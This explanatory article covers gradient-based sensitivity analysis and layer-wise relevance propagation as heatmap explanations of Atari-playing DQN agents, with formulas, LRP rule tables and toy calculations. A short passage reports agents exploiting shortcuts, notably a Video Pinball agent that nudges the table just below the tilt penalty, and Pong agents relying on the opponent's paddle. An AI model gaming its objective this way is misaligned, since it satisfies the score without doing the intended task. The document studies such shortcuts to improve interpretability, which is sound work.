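# Sensitivity analysis and layer-wise relevance propagation as explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents

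## What does a heatmap of a game-playing agent show?

Sensitivity analysis and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are two methods for explaining what a neural network computes from an image. Each gives every pixel a score, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap laid over the image. Sensitivity analysis scores a pixel by how strongly a small change in it would change the network's output. (Global sensitivity analysis in statistics is a different method, which studies how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects uncertainty in its result.) LRP divides the output itself among the pixels. Researchers developed both methods for image classifiers and later applied them to agents that learn to play video games. For these agents, the image is a frame of the game, and the output is typically an estimate of the points still to come.

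### The agent and its network

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives a description of the situation (the state), picks an action and gets a reward, which in an Atari game comes from the score. Nobody labels the right action. Training favours actions that bring in the most reward over the long run, with later rewards counting for less: a reward that arrives $k$ steps later counts $\gamma^k$ times its size, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, written $\pi$. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions of two quantities that the rest of the subject depends on. The Q-value is the discounted reward that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state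 $s$ and following its policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\,\right]$$

A Q-value measures how good one move is in a given state. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of the Q-values in that state, weighted by how often the policy picks each move, so it measures how good the state is overall.

Most work on these two heatmap methods examines the deep Q-network (DQN), which the AI company DeepMind first described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). A larger version followed in 2015. Kumaran and Hassabis reported in *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) that this version beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of 49 Atari games, with the same architecture and settings in every game.

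A raw Atari frame has 210 × 160 coloured pixels. Preprocessing turns it grey, shrinks it to 84 × 84 and stacks it with the three frames before it, since a single still picture does not show which way a ball is moving. The network therefore receives 4 × 84 × 84 numbers, 28,224 in all, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). They pass through three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and then through two fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. These are the sizes for Breakout in the 2015 version:

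| Layer | What it computes | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Four grey frames | 4 × 84 × 84 |
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters of 8 × 8, moved 4 pixels at a time | 32 × 20 × 20 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters of 4 × 4, moved 2 at a time | 64 × 9 × 9 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters of 3 × 3, moved 1 at a time | 64 × 7 × 7 |
| Fully connected 1 | Weighted sums of all 3,136 values | 512 |
| Fully connected 2 | Weighted sums of all 512 values | 4 Q-values |

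Every layer except the last uses ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer outputs four Q-values, one each for moving left, moving right, pressing "fire" and doing nothing. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from an occasional random move.

To train the network, the algorithm stores past experience in a replay memory and draws random samples from it. For each sample, it compares the network's Q-value for the action taken with a better-informed estimate, which is the reward received plus the discounted highest Q-value in the next state. It then adjusts the weights to narrow the gap. Nothing in this procedure identifies balls, paddles or bricks, so the network must learn any use of them from the pixels and the score.

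The design is old for the field but still in use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches the same stack of layers.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) studies an actor-critic agent, which outputs a probability for each action (the actor) and, separately, an estimate of the state's value (the critic). An investigator can therefore draw one heatmap for the choice of action and another for the value estimate. A DQN has no such split, because each of its Q-values combines how good the state is with how good the action is.

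### Breakout and the tunnel

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play. A wall of bricks sits near the top. When the ball hits a brick, the brick disappears, the score rises and the ball bounces away. When the ball gets past the paddle, the player loses a turn. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) gives the highest possible score as 896, which requires clearing two full screens of bricks, with each screen worth 448 points.

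A good player digs a tunnel by repeatedly hitting the same side column of the wall until a gap runs all the way through. The ball can then slip behind the wall and bounce between the ceiling and the topmost bricks, scoring many times without the player having to hit it. Zahavy and colleagues point out that discounting makes the tunnel even more attractive, because the points arrive in quick succession.

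DQN agents learn this strategy without help, and anyone who watches them play can see it. Zahavy and colleagues also found evidence of it inside the network. They recorded the activations of a DQN's last hidden layer over 120,000 game states and grouped similar ones. One set of groups corresponded to carving a tunnel on the left, and once the agent entered that set, it did not leave until the tunnel was open. The network's value estimate rose as the agent cleared the bricks in the column and peaked when it removed the last one. The tunnel is therefore a useful test case for a heatmap method, because evidence that doesn't depend on heatmaps suggests that something about the tunnel affects the Q-values.

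### Two questions about one number

A heatmap of this sort explains one number at a time. For a DQN, it is usually the Q-value of the highest-rated action. Asking how the pixels relate to that number could mean asking what would change it or what makes it up.

A grocery bill shows the difference between what makes up a total and what would change it most. Suppose a shopper buys ten kilos of potatoes at €2 a kilo and 200 grams of cheese at €15 a kilo, for a total of €23. Potatoes make up €20 of the bill. However, an extra 100 grams of cheese would add €1.50, while the same amount of potatoes would add only 20 cents. Saffron that the shopper didn't buy makes up none of the bill, but adding 100 grams of it would change the total the most. Both rankings are correct, but a shopper who confused them would draw the wrong conclusions.

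Sensitivity analysis computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel. The resulting heatmap, called a gradient map, shows how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides the output itself among the pixels. It passes the output back through the layers so that the pixel scores in the resulting relevance map add up to the Q-value. Because the effect of one pixel depends on the others, there is no single obvious way to divide the Q-value. LRP needs rules for doing so, and different rules give different maps.

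Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that a gradient method does not, strictly speaking, explain a prediction, because it describes how the function varies near the input, not how it arrived at its value. That seems right, but someone who wants to know how to change an agent's decision may well prefer the gradient. Greydanus and colleagues credit gradients with a clear mathematical meaning but object that following them tends to lead to images that could never occur in the game.

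Perturbation maps form a third family. The investigator alters part of the frame, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. It is hard to remove information from a frame without adding any. A grey square pasted over the ball hides it, but also adds a new object with four edges. Greydanus and colleagues therefore blend the frame with a blurred copy of itself around one point, which makes the position of anything small there uncertain. They score the point by half the squared change in the output and repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction. Other researchers mask whole objects and measure the change in the Q-value. Like gradient maps, perturbation maps show how the output responds to a change in the input, but here the change is sizeable and the investigator chooses it. They also take more computation, because each altered frame needs its own pass through the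 network.

### Why a high score is not enough

An agent can score well while relying on something that no human player would use. Greydanus and colleagues deliberately built such agents. They added a few "hint" pixels at the top of each frame that encoded the move an expert agent would most likely make, and trained new agents to imitate the expert. Control agents received random hints. Both groups reached human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. Perturbation maps distinguished the groups because the maps of agents given real hints highlighted the hint pixels. Of 31 students who compared one agent of each type, 35.5% judged the control agent more robust from video alone, and 58.1% did so after seeing the maps.

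An agent can learn a shortcut that nobody deliberately introduced. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a DQN that played Video Pinball better than humans, and their relevance maps showed no weight on the flippers. The agent never needed them because it steered the ball by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting.

A heatmap can mark the right objects and still mislead a viewer about how the agent uses them, as happened in Pong, a game of table tennis against a computer opponent. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) presents a DQN that thoroughly beats its opponent and whose heatmaps sensibly mark the ball and both paddles. Yet when the experimenters hid the opponent's paddle, the agent could no longer return the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and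 colleagues (2025) explain that the opponent's paddle moves up and down with the ball, and Pong agents use it to infer the ball's height. They conclude that only altering the game can expose such a shortcut. The hint-pixel experiment suggests that this conclusion is a little too strong, at least where the shortcut occupies its own pixels.

### How the methods reached Atari agents

The first heatmaps of game-playing agents were gradient maps. In late 2015, Wang and colleagues borrowed the technique from image classification to examine an agent playing the driving game Enduro. Zahavy and colleagues applied it to DQNs in 2016 and found large gradients on the digits of the score display. They suspected that this was why Breakout agents of the time stalled at around 450 points, since the second screen of bricks looks just like the first except for the score. Greydanus and colleagues used blurring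 instead because they found the gradient maps of agents generally poor.

Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to follow Breakout agents through training. They also ran sensitivity analysis on the same agents and got markedly different results.

Heatmaps have since become a common way to explain single decisions, but not agents in general. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and counts 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain individual actions and 13 that explain sequences of play. Of the works on individual actions, 32 use heatmaps: 15 take them from attention modules (parts of a network that weight regions of the image), 10 use perturbations and 7 use gradients. The survey does not count LRP as a separate category, but *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for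 Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) treats it as one of three main families of methods, alongside gradients and perturbations, and uses it as the primary method.

Researchers rely heavily on heatmaps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a critical study of the practice, reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour that cited heatmaps as evidence. According to Beylier and colleagues, researchers usually draw maps for a few frames of one trained agent and then interpret them by eye, which makes it easy to invent explanations after the fact. Only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field compare their explanations with those of another method.

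## How does sensitivity analysis produce its map?

An investigator draws a gradient map by computing the derivative of the chosen Q-value with respect to every pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented such maps for image classifiers. The main difference for a DQN is that every screen position appears four times, once in each frame.

### From a Q-value to a heatmap

Backpropagation computes the derivatives. Training uses the same procedure to work out how to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues down to the pixels. It starts at the last layer with a 1 for the chosen Q-value and a 0 for the other three, then moves backwards through the network. Each unit takes the signals from the units it feeds, multiplies each one by the weight of the connection, and adds up the results. A ReLU unit passes this total back if its output for this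 input was positive, and passes back zero otherwise. A single backward pass gives a partial derivative for each of the 28,224 input numbers.

A toy network with two pixels shows the arithmetic. Suppose that

$$Q = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

and that the pixels have brightness $x_1 = 0.3$ and $x_2 = 0.2$. The first unit outputs 0.4 and the second outputs zero, so $Q = 1.2$. Only the first unit passes a signal back, which makes the derivatives $3 \times 2 = 6$ for the first pixel and $3 \times (-1) = -3$ for the second. Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 would raise $Q$ by 0.06, and brightening the second by the same amount would lower it by 0.03.

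In a DQN, the four derivatives at each screen position still have to become one score. Lapuschkin and colleagues take their ℓ2 norm: they square the four numbers, add them up and take the square root. If $x_{k,p}$ is the brightness of position $p$ in frame $k$, the score is

$$S_p = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left(\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial x_{k,p}}\right)^2}$$

$S_p$ is the maximum rate at which a tiny change of fixed size at position $p$, across the four frames, can change the Q-value. Because the norm discards the sign, a bright spot on the map may mark a place where extra brightness would raise the Q-value or one where it would lower it. The map also doesn't show which frame matters. Wang and colleagues instead took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the frames separate, while *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and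 Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) mostly showed the derivatives for the latest frame only, with separate colours for positive and negative.

The last step, turning the scores into colours, affects what a viewer notices. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observed that a few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest. They suggested capping these outliers at the 99th percentile, because otherwise the map can come out almost entirely black.

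### What the scores add up to

If one squares the scores and adds them over the whole frame, the total is the squared length of the gradient:

$$\sum_p S_p^2 = \lVert \nabla_x Q(s,a) \rVert^2$$

In the toy network this total is $36 + 9 = 45$, while the Q-value is 1.2. The two numbers have no fixed relation, because adding 100 to every Q-value would leave the map unchanged. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, therefore describe sensitivity analysis as a decomposition of the function's local variation. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) likewise states that, for text, the squared length of the gradient is not directly related to the amount of evidence for a category.

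This limitation is easy to see in an agent with no hidden layers that computes its Q-value as a weighted sum of the pixels, $Q = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. The derivative with respect to pixel $i$ is $w_i$, whatever the frame contains, so the gradient map is the same wherever the ball is, and even when there is no ball. The map therefore cannot explain why the Q-value might be 1 in one frame and 20 in another.

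A DQN is not linear, so its maps change from frame to frame, but only because different ReLU units switch on and off. Two frames that activate exactly the same units get the same map, even if their Q-values differ. For example, in a ReLU network without constant terms, halving the brightness of every pixel would halve the Q-value and leave the gradient map unchanged.

Within these limits, a gradient map is accurate. For a small enough change to the input, multiplying each derivative by the change in its pixel and adding up the results gives the change in the Q-value. The map is therefore a good guide to where tiny disturbances could change an agent's behavior, and Smilkov and colleagues note that attacks on image classifiers exploit the few pixels with unusually large gradients. The map also depends only on the function that the network computes, so two networks that give the same output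 for every input have the same gradients, however differently their layers are built. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call this property implementation invariance in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and show that LRP lacks it.

Pixels in a video game rarely change by a small amount. When the ball moves, several pixels go from black to bright and several others go back to black, and the derivative at the current frame may not predict the effect of such large changes. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A dark area in a gradient map therefore means that slight changes there would have little effect, but the network may still depend on that area.

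### Why the maps look noisy

Gradient maps often have high scores scattered over pixels that seem to have nothing to do with the task. Smilkov and colleagues don't rule out that these pixels matter to the network, but they think it more likely that the derivative fluctuates sharply. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into regions within which the gradient is constant. The gradient jumps at the boundaries, where a unit switches on or off. In the toy network, brightening the second pixel from 0.2 to 0.4 switches on the second unit and changes the two derivatives from 6 and −3 to 5 and −2. At 0.7 the first unit has switched off, and the derivatives are −1 and 1. The first pixel's score has dropped from 6 to 1 although that pixel stayed the same.

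Real networks have many such boundaries close together. Smilkov and colleagues took an image, added noise too faint for a person to notice, and tracked the derivatives with respect to one pixel along the straight line between the original and the noisy image. The derivatives changed considerably, even though the network classified every image along that line correctly.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how this gets worse with depth. They built networks that take a single number as input, with 200 ReLU units in each layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradient at one input was almost useless for predicting the gradient at the next. They also proved that, for typical pairs of inputs,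 the correlation between the two gradients is $1/2^L$ in a plain network with $L$ layers. The correlation falls because a gradient is a sum over all the paths of active units from input to output, and each extra layer reduces the share of those paths that is active for both inputs.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a DQN. With four ReLU layers, the formula would give a correlation of about 1/16, which is low but well above the zero correlation of white noise. The proof concerns untrained, fully connected networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. The proof also assumes "typical" inputs, any two of which both activate only a quarter of the units in each layer. Two successive Breakout frames differ in a handful of pixels, so they probably activate far more units in common. The result makes it plausible that agents' gradient maps flicker from frame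 to frame, but it does not measure how much.

The convolutional layers can add a regular pattern to the map. In a DQN, the first filters are 8 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time, so away from the edges, pixels 4 apart in a row are multiplied by the same filter weights. If the filters have large weights in one column, faint stripes will appear in the map every 4 pixels. The agent of Greydanus and colleagues is more prone to such patterns because it has four layers of 3 × 3 filters that move 2 pixels at a time. Every second row and column therefore falls under twice as many filter positions as its neighbours, and the imbalance can build up from layer to layer. Some of the poor quality that they saw in gradient maps may come from this design and not from gradients as such.

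### Attempts to improve the map

Several methods start from the gradient and try to fix one of these faults. Researchers developed them for image classifiers, and some run into problems on Atari frames, which are mostly black.

**Gradient × input** multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own brightness:

$$R_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input is meant to turn a measure of sensitivity into a measure of contribution. As Montavon and colleagues put it, a pixel then counts as relevant if it is present in the data and the model reacts to it. For a ReLU network without constant terms, the scores add up exactly to the output. In the toy network, they are $6 \times 0.3 = 1.8$ and $-3 \times 0.2 = -0.6$, which add up to 1.2. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the scores equal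 those of a basic form of LRP under certain conditions. However, a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0. Smilkov and colleagues point out that the map can therefore never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly. In Breakout, the map can never highlight any of the background or any gap in the wall.

**SmoothGrad**, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, tackles the noise. It adds random noise to the input many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

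$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Jumps specific to one spot in the input space then tend to cancel out. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with $\sigma$ at 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy pixel values fall outside the valid range and that these samples add noise of their own, in a proportion as high as 12.62% in an image classification experiment. The problem should be worse for Atari, because a black pixel is at the bottom of the range and half of the values that SmoothGrad draws for it fall below that range.

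**Integrated gradients**, from Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with flat regions. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is one half, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The method needs between 20 and 300 gradient computations per map. Its scores also depend on the baseline, so black pixels again score zero when the baseline is black.

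**Guided backpropagation**, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, changes the backward pass itself. In ordinary backpropagation a ReLU unit blocks the signal if the unit was inactive. Here it also blocks any negative signal, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. If $a$ is the unit's output and $g$ the signal that arrives from above, the unit passes on

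$$g' = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } a > 0 \text{ and } g > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The aim is to show only the features that excite units which in turn increase the output. The maps are much cleaner, but their values are no longer derivatives of the output, so they are no longer guaranteed to predict the effect of a small change correctly. That is the only guarantee the plain gradient offers.

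**Grad-CAM** gives up on single pixels. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the gradient only as far down as the last convolutional layer. Each filter in that layer produces a small image of its own, called a feature map. The method averages the gradient over each feature map $A^k$, which has $Z$ cells, uses the average as a weight, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

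Averaging removes much of the noise, and the resulting map marks regions where the network detected something that favours the chosen output. The map is coarse because the last convolutional layer of a DQN has only 7 × 7 cells. After enlargement, each cell covers a patch of 12 × 12 pixels, which is far bigger than the ball in Breakout.

### Gradient maps of game-playing agents

Wang and colleagues used plain gradients to check a new design, the dueling network, in which one stream of layers estimates the value of the state and another estimates each action's advantage over that value. They drew a map for each stream. In Enduro, the value stream responded to the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream responded strongly only when a car was immediately ahead. This fits the design's purpose, though the published example covers only two moments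 of play.

Greydanus and colleagues object that gradients lead to impossible images, and they connect this objection to how their own blurring method works. Blurring one spot is also a step in some direction of the input space, and their perturbation score approximates the squared slope in that direction. They suggest that their maps are easier to read because the direction always corresponds to something meaningful, namely uncertainty about what is at that spot. If so, the problem with gradient maps is less the use of derivatives than the inclusion of every possible direction at once. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and their case against gradient maps is based on a side-by-side visual comparison.

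Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, adapted Grad-CAM to the actor of an actor-critic agent. They took the gradient of the chosen action's score before it was converted into a probability, and replaced the final ReLU with a smoother function that lets some negative values through. They then compared fully trained agents with less trained ones on the same frames, taken from games one of the researchers had played. In Pong, the less trained agent's maps followed the ball. The fully trained agent won every game 21–0 by repeating a single winning shot, and its maps mostly did not follow the ball. Greydanus and colleagues had seen much the same in their own Pong agent using perturbation maps, which lends the finding some support.

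Other examples from Weitkamp and colleagues are harder to judge. In the shooting game BeamRider, the map highlighted the symbols for unused torpedoes even when the agent chose an action that did not fire one. In the submarine game Seaquest, the map did not strongly highlight the oxygen bar when an agent that had never learned to surface for air ran out of oxygen. They suggest that the agent had not connected the bar with the end of the game. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by altering the bar and checking whether the agent's choices changed.

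Rosynski and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison. They applied plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and three combinations of these, two of them new, to several kinds of agent in Breakout and Seaquest. They judged plain gradients "only very poorly suited for debugging" because the maps mix important features with so much noise. Guided backpropagation gave the clearest and steadiest maps. Grad-CAM worked best on the first convolutional layer rather than the last, and missed some features completely, including the oxygen bar. They found no visible link between Grad-CAM's maps and the agent's action, although the method is supposed to single out what favours a particular action.

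The best evidence that such maps can help with debugging comes from errors the researchers made in building their own agents. One of their Seaquest agents scored more than 3,000 points, which gave no hint of a fault. Guided backpropagation, applied to each stream separately, showed strong but chaotic gradients in the value stream. The researchers traced these to two programming errors, a wrongly connected layer and a faulty merger of the two streams. For another agent, one of the new methods, which combines Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, produced readable maps after 325 games, while the score showed no learning until about 1,500. These are anecdotes from one project, but they are fairly convincing evidence that the maps can help find faults such as a broken layer, which is a more modest task than explaining why a working agent moves left.

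In Breakout, however, the researchers' plain gradient map did respond to the area at the top where the ball breaks through the wall. They took this as a sign that the agent had begun to learn where high rewards lie. Grad-CAM missed the same area. A plain gradient map can therefore mark the area that matters for the tunnel strategy, at least for one agent in one frame, although Lapuschkin and colleagues found no such response in theirs.

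Researchers have also used gradient maps in training, where no one needs to inspect them. In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train simulated walking robots from video without specifying the task in advance. They found that the encoder, the part of the network that condenses each image, tended to respond to irrelevant parts of the picture. To correct this, they compute the gradient of the value estimate with respect to the image, keep only the pixels with the largest gradients and blank out the rest. They then train the encoder so that both the masked and the full image can be used to predict what comes next, given the action, and which action was taken, given what came next.

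In a test where the robot had to stand, value estimates from the new encoder tracked the robot's actual rewards more closely than estimates from the old one. The encoders differ in their prediction tasks as well as their masks, so this comparison alone cannot show how much the gradients contributed. Such a mask can also leave in some irrelevant pixels and still improve training, so it has to meet a lower standard than an explanation does.

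## How does layer-wise relevance propagation produce its map?

Like sensitivity analysis, LRP makes a single backward pass through the network, but it sends back shares of the Q-value instead of derivatives. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines the method by a set of constraints, without prescribing an exact calculation.

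### Dividing the Q-value layer by layer

LRP starts with an ordinary forward pass and records the output of every unit. It then sets the relevance of the chosen action's output unit to that action's Q-value, and the relevance of the other three output units to zero. If the Q-value is 10, LRP divides these 10 points among the 512 units of the last hidden layer, according to how much each one contributed. It then divides each unit's share among the units below it, and so on down to the pixels.

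A unit usually feeds several units in the next layer, so it receives several shares, and its relevance is their sum. If $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, Lapuschkin and colleagues write the step from one layer to the layer below as

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

where $q_{ij}$ measures how much unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$. For each unit $j$, the fractions add up to 1, so no relevance appears or disappears on the way down:

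$$\sum_p R_p = \dots = \sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j = \dots = Q(s,a)$$

This property, called conservation, is the main constraint Bach and colleagues set. It puts the scores in units of discounted reward, so a pixel that scores 0.5 accounts for half a point of the reward the network predicts. An investigator can also add up the scores in any part of the frame to get that part's share of the Q-value.

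Conservation alone doesn't make a map informative. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that conservation holds even if every pixel gets an equal share of the output, or if the first pixel gets all of it. Whether a map is informative depends on how one measures the contribution $q_{ij}$, and each LRP rule measures it differently.

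### The rules

The obvious measure is the amount that unit $i$ added to the weighted sum of unit $j$, $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, where $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ (or the brightness, if $i$ is a pixel) and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection. Using this measure directly gives the basic rule, also known as LRP-0.

The toy network from the previous section, $Q = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ with $x_1 = 0.3$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, shows how the rules differ. Only the first hidden unit is active, so it receives the whole Q-value of 1.2. The two pixels contributed 0.6 and −0.2 to that unit's input sum of 0.4. The basic rule gives the first pixel $0.6/0.4 \times 1.2 = 1.8$ and the second $-0.2/0.4 \times 1.2 = -0.6$. The negative score means that the second pixel lowered the Q-value.

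The table shows the results of using other rules for this last step. A superscript + or − keeps only the positive or negative values, $n$ is the number of inputs to the unit, and $l$ and $h$ are the lowest and highest possible pixel values (here 0 and 1).

| Rule | Fraction of $R_j$ passed to input $i$ | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $\dfrac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}$ | 1.8 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
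| ε, with ε = 0.1 | $\dfrac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j})}$ | 1.44 | −0.48 | 0.96 |
| αβ, with α = 2, β = −1 | $\alpha\dfrac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} + \beta\dfrac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}$ | 2.4 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| γ, with γ = 1 | $\dfrac{a_i(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}$ | 1.44 | −0.24 | 1.2 |
| α1β0 | $\dfrac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}$ | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
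| w² | $\dfrac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}$ | 0.96 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| Flat | $\dfrac{1}{n}$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Box ($z^{\mathcal{B}}$) | $\dfrac{z_{ij} - l\,w_{ij}^+ - h\,w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} (z_{i'j} - l\,w_{i'j}^+ - h\,w_{i'j}^-)}$ | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.2 |

The ε rule adds a small number to the denominator so that the fraction cannot grow without limit when the contributions nearly cancel. The rule does not fully conserve relevance because ε absorbs some of it, and Bach and colleagues note that a very large ε absorbs all of it. The loss is greatest for units whose weighted sum is small, which makes the map less noisy. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses a fairly large ε of 0.1 for this reason.

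The αβ rule handles positive and negative contributions separately and lets the investigator choose how much weight each gets. Bach and colleagues require that α + β = 1, so β is negative whenever α is above 1. Some software puts the minus sign in the formula instead, so Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview* requires that α − β = 1. The two conventions agree on α1β0, which drops negative contributions. For inputs that cannot be negative, α1β0 is the same as what many papers call the z⁺ rule.

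The γ rule is a compromise that keeps negative contributions but increases the positive weights, so the negative scores shrink as γ grows. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes that the γ rule becomes the z⁺ rule as γ approaches infinity.

The w² rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, and the flat rule divides it equally, so neither depends on the input values. Neither introduces negative scores, and both produce less sparse maps than α1β0 because every pixel with a non-zero weight receives some relevance. Researchers use them only in the lowest layers.

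### What the positive-only rule leaves out

If every layer uses α1β0 and the Q-value is positive, no pixel can have a negative score. Suppose one input adds 5 to a unit's sum and another subtracts 4. The unit outputs 1, and α1β0 gives all the relevance to the first input, so the map doesn't show that the second input reduced the output from 5 to 1.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* objects that such methods assume the input contains no negative evidence, which was not true in the paper's image and text tasks. The assumption probably fails in Breakout too, where a ball about to slip past the paddle ought to lower the Q-value. An α1β0 map could highlight that ball only if the ball also excited some units that raised the Q-value.

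There is a practical argument on the other side. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* tests LRP on three image classifiers by removing the most relevant parts of 1,000 test images first and tracking how the output falls. The maps were worse at identifying what the classifier depended on when the αβ rule gave too much weight to negative contributions, or when γ was too low. One likely reason is that negative relevance can build up. With α = 2 and β = −1, the positive and negative scores can both grow from layer to layer while their total stays the same, as in the table's small example of 2.4 and −1.2. With α1β0, each unit passes on only fractions of its relevance between 0 and 1, so the scores cannot grow in this way however large the weights are. A gradient has no such limit because it is built from products of the weights.

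So α1β0 gives steadier maps by discarding real information. Critics also charge that the resulting maps barely depend on the network's later layers.

### The basic rule is almost gradient × input

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives nearly the same map as gradient × input. The proof is short. Let $c_j = R_j / a_j$ be the relevance of an active unit per unit of output. If the network has no constant terms, the output of an active ReLU unit equals its weighted sum, $a_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$. The basic rule then becomes

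$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j} R_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, c_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, c_j$$

Backpropagation computes derivatives by the same step. Both calculations start with a 1 at the output, since the output's relevance is the Q-value itself, and in both of them inactive units pass nothing on. When the calculation reaches the pixels, $c_p$ is the derivative, and so

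$$R_p = x_p\,\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial x_p}$$

This is why the basic rule's scores for the toy network, 1.8 and −0.6, match those of gradient × input.

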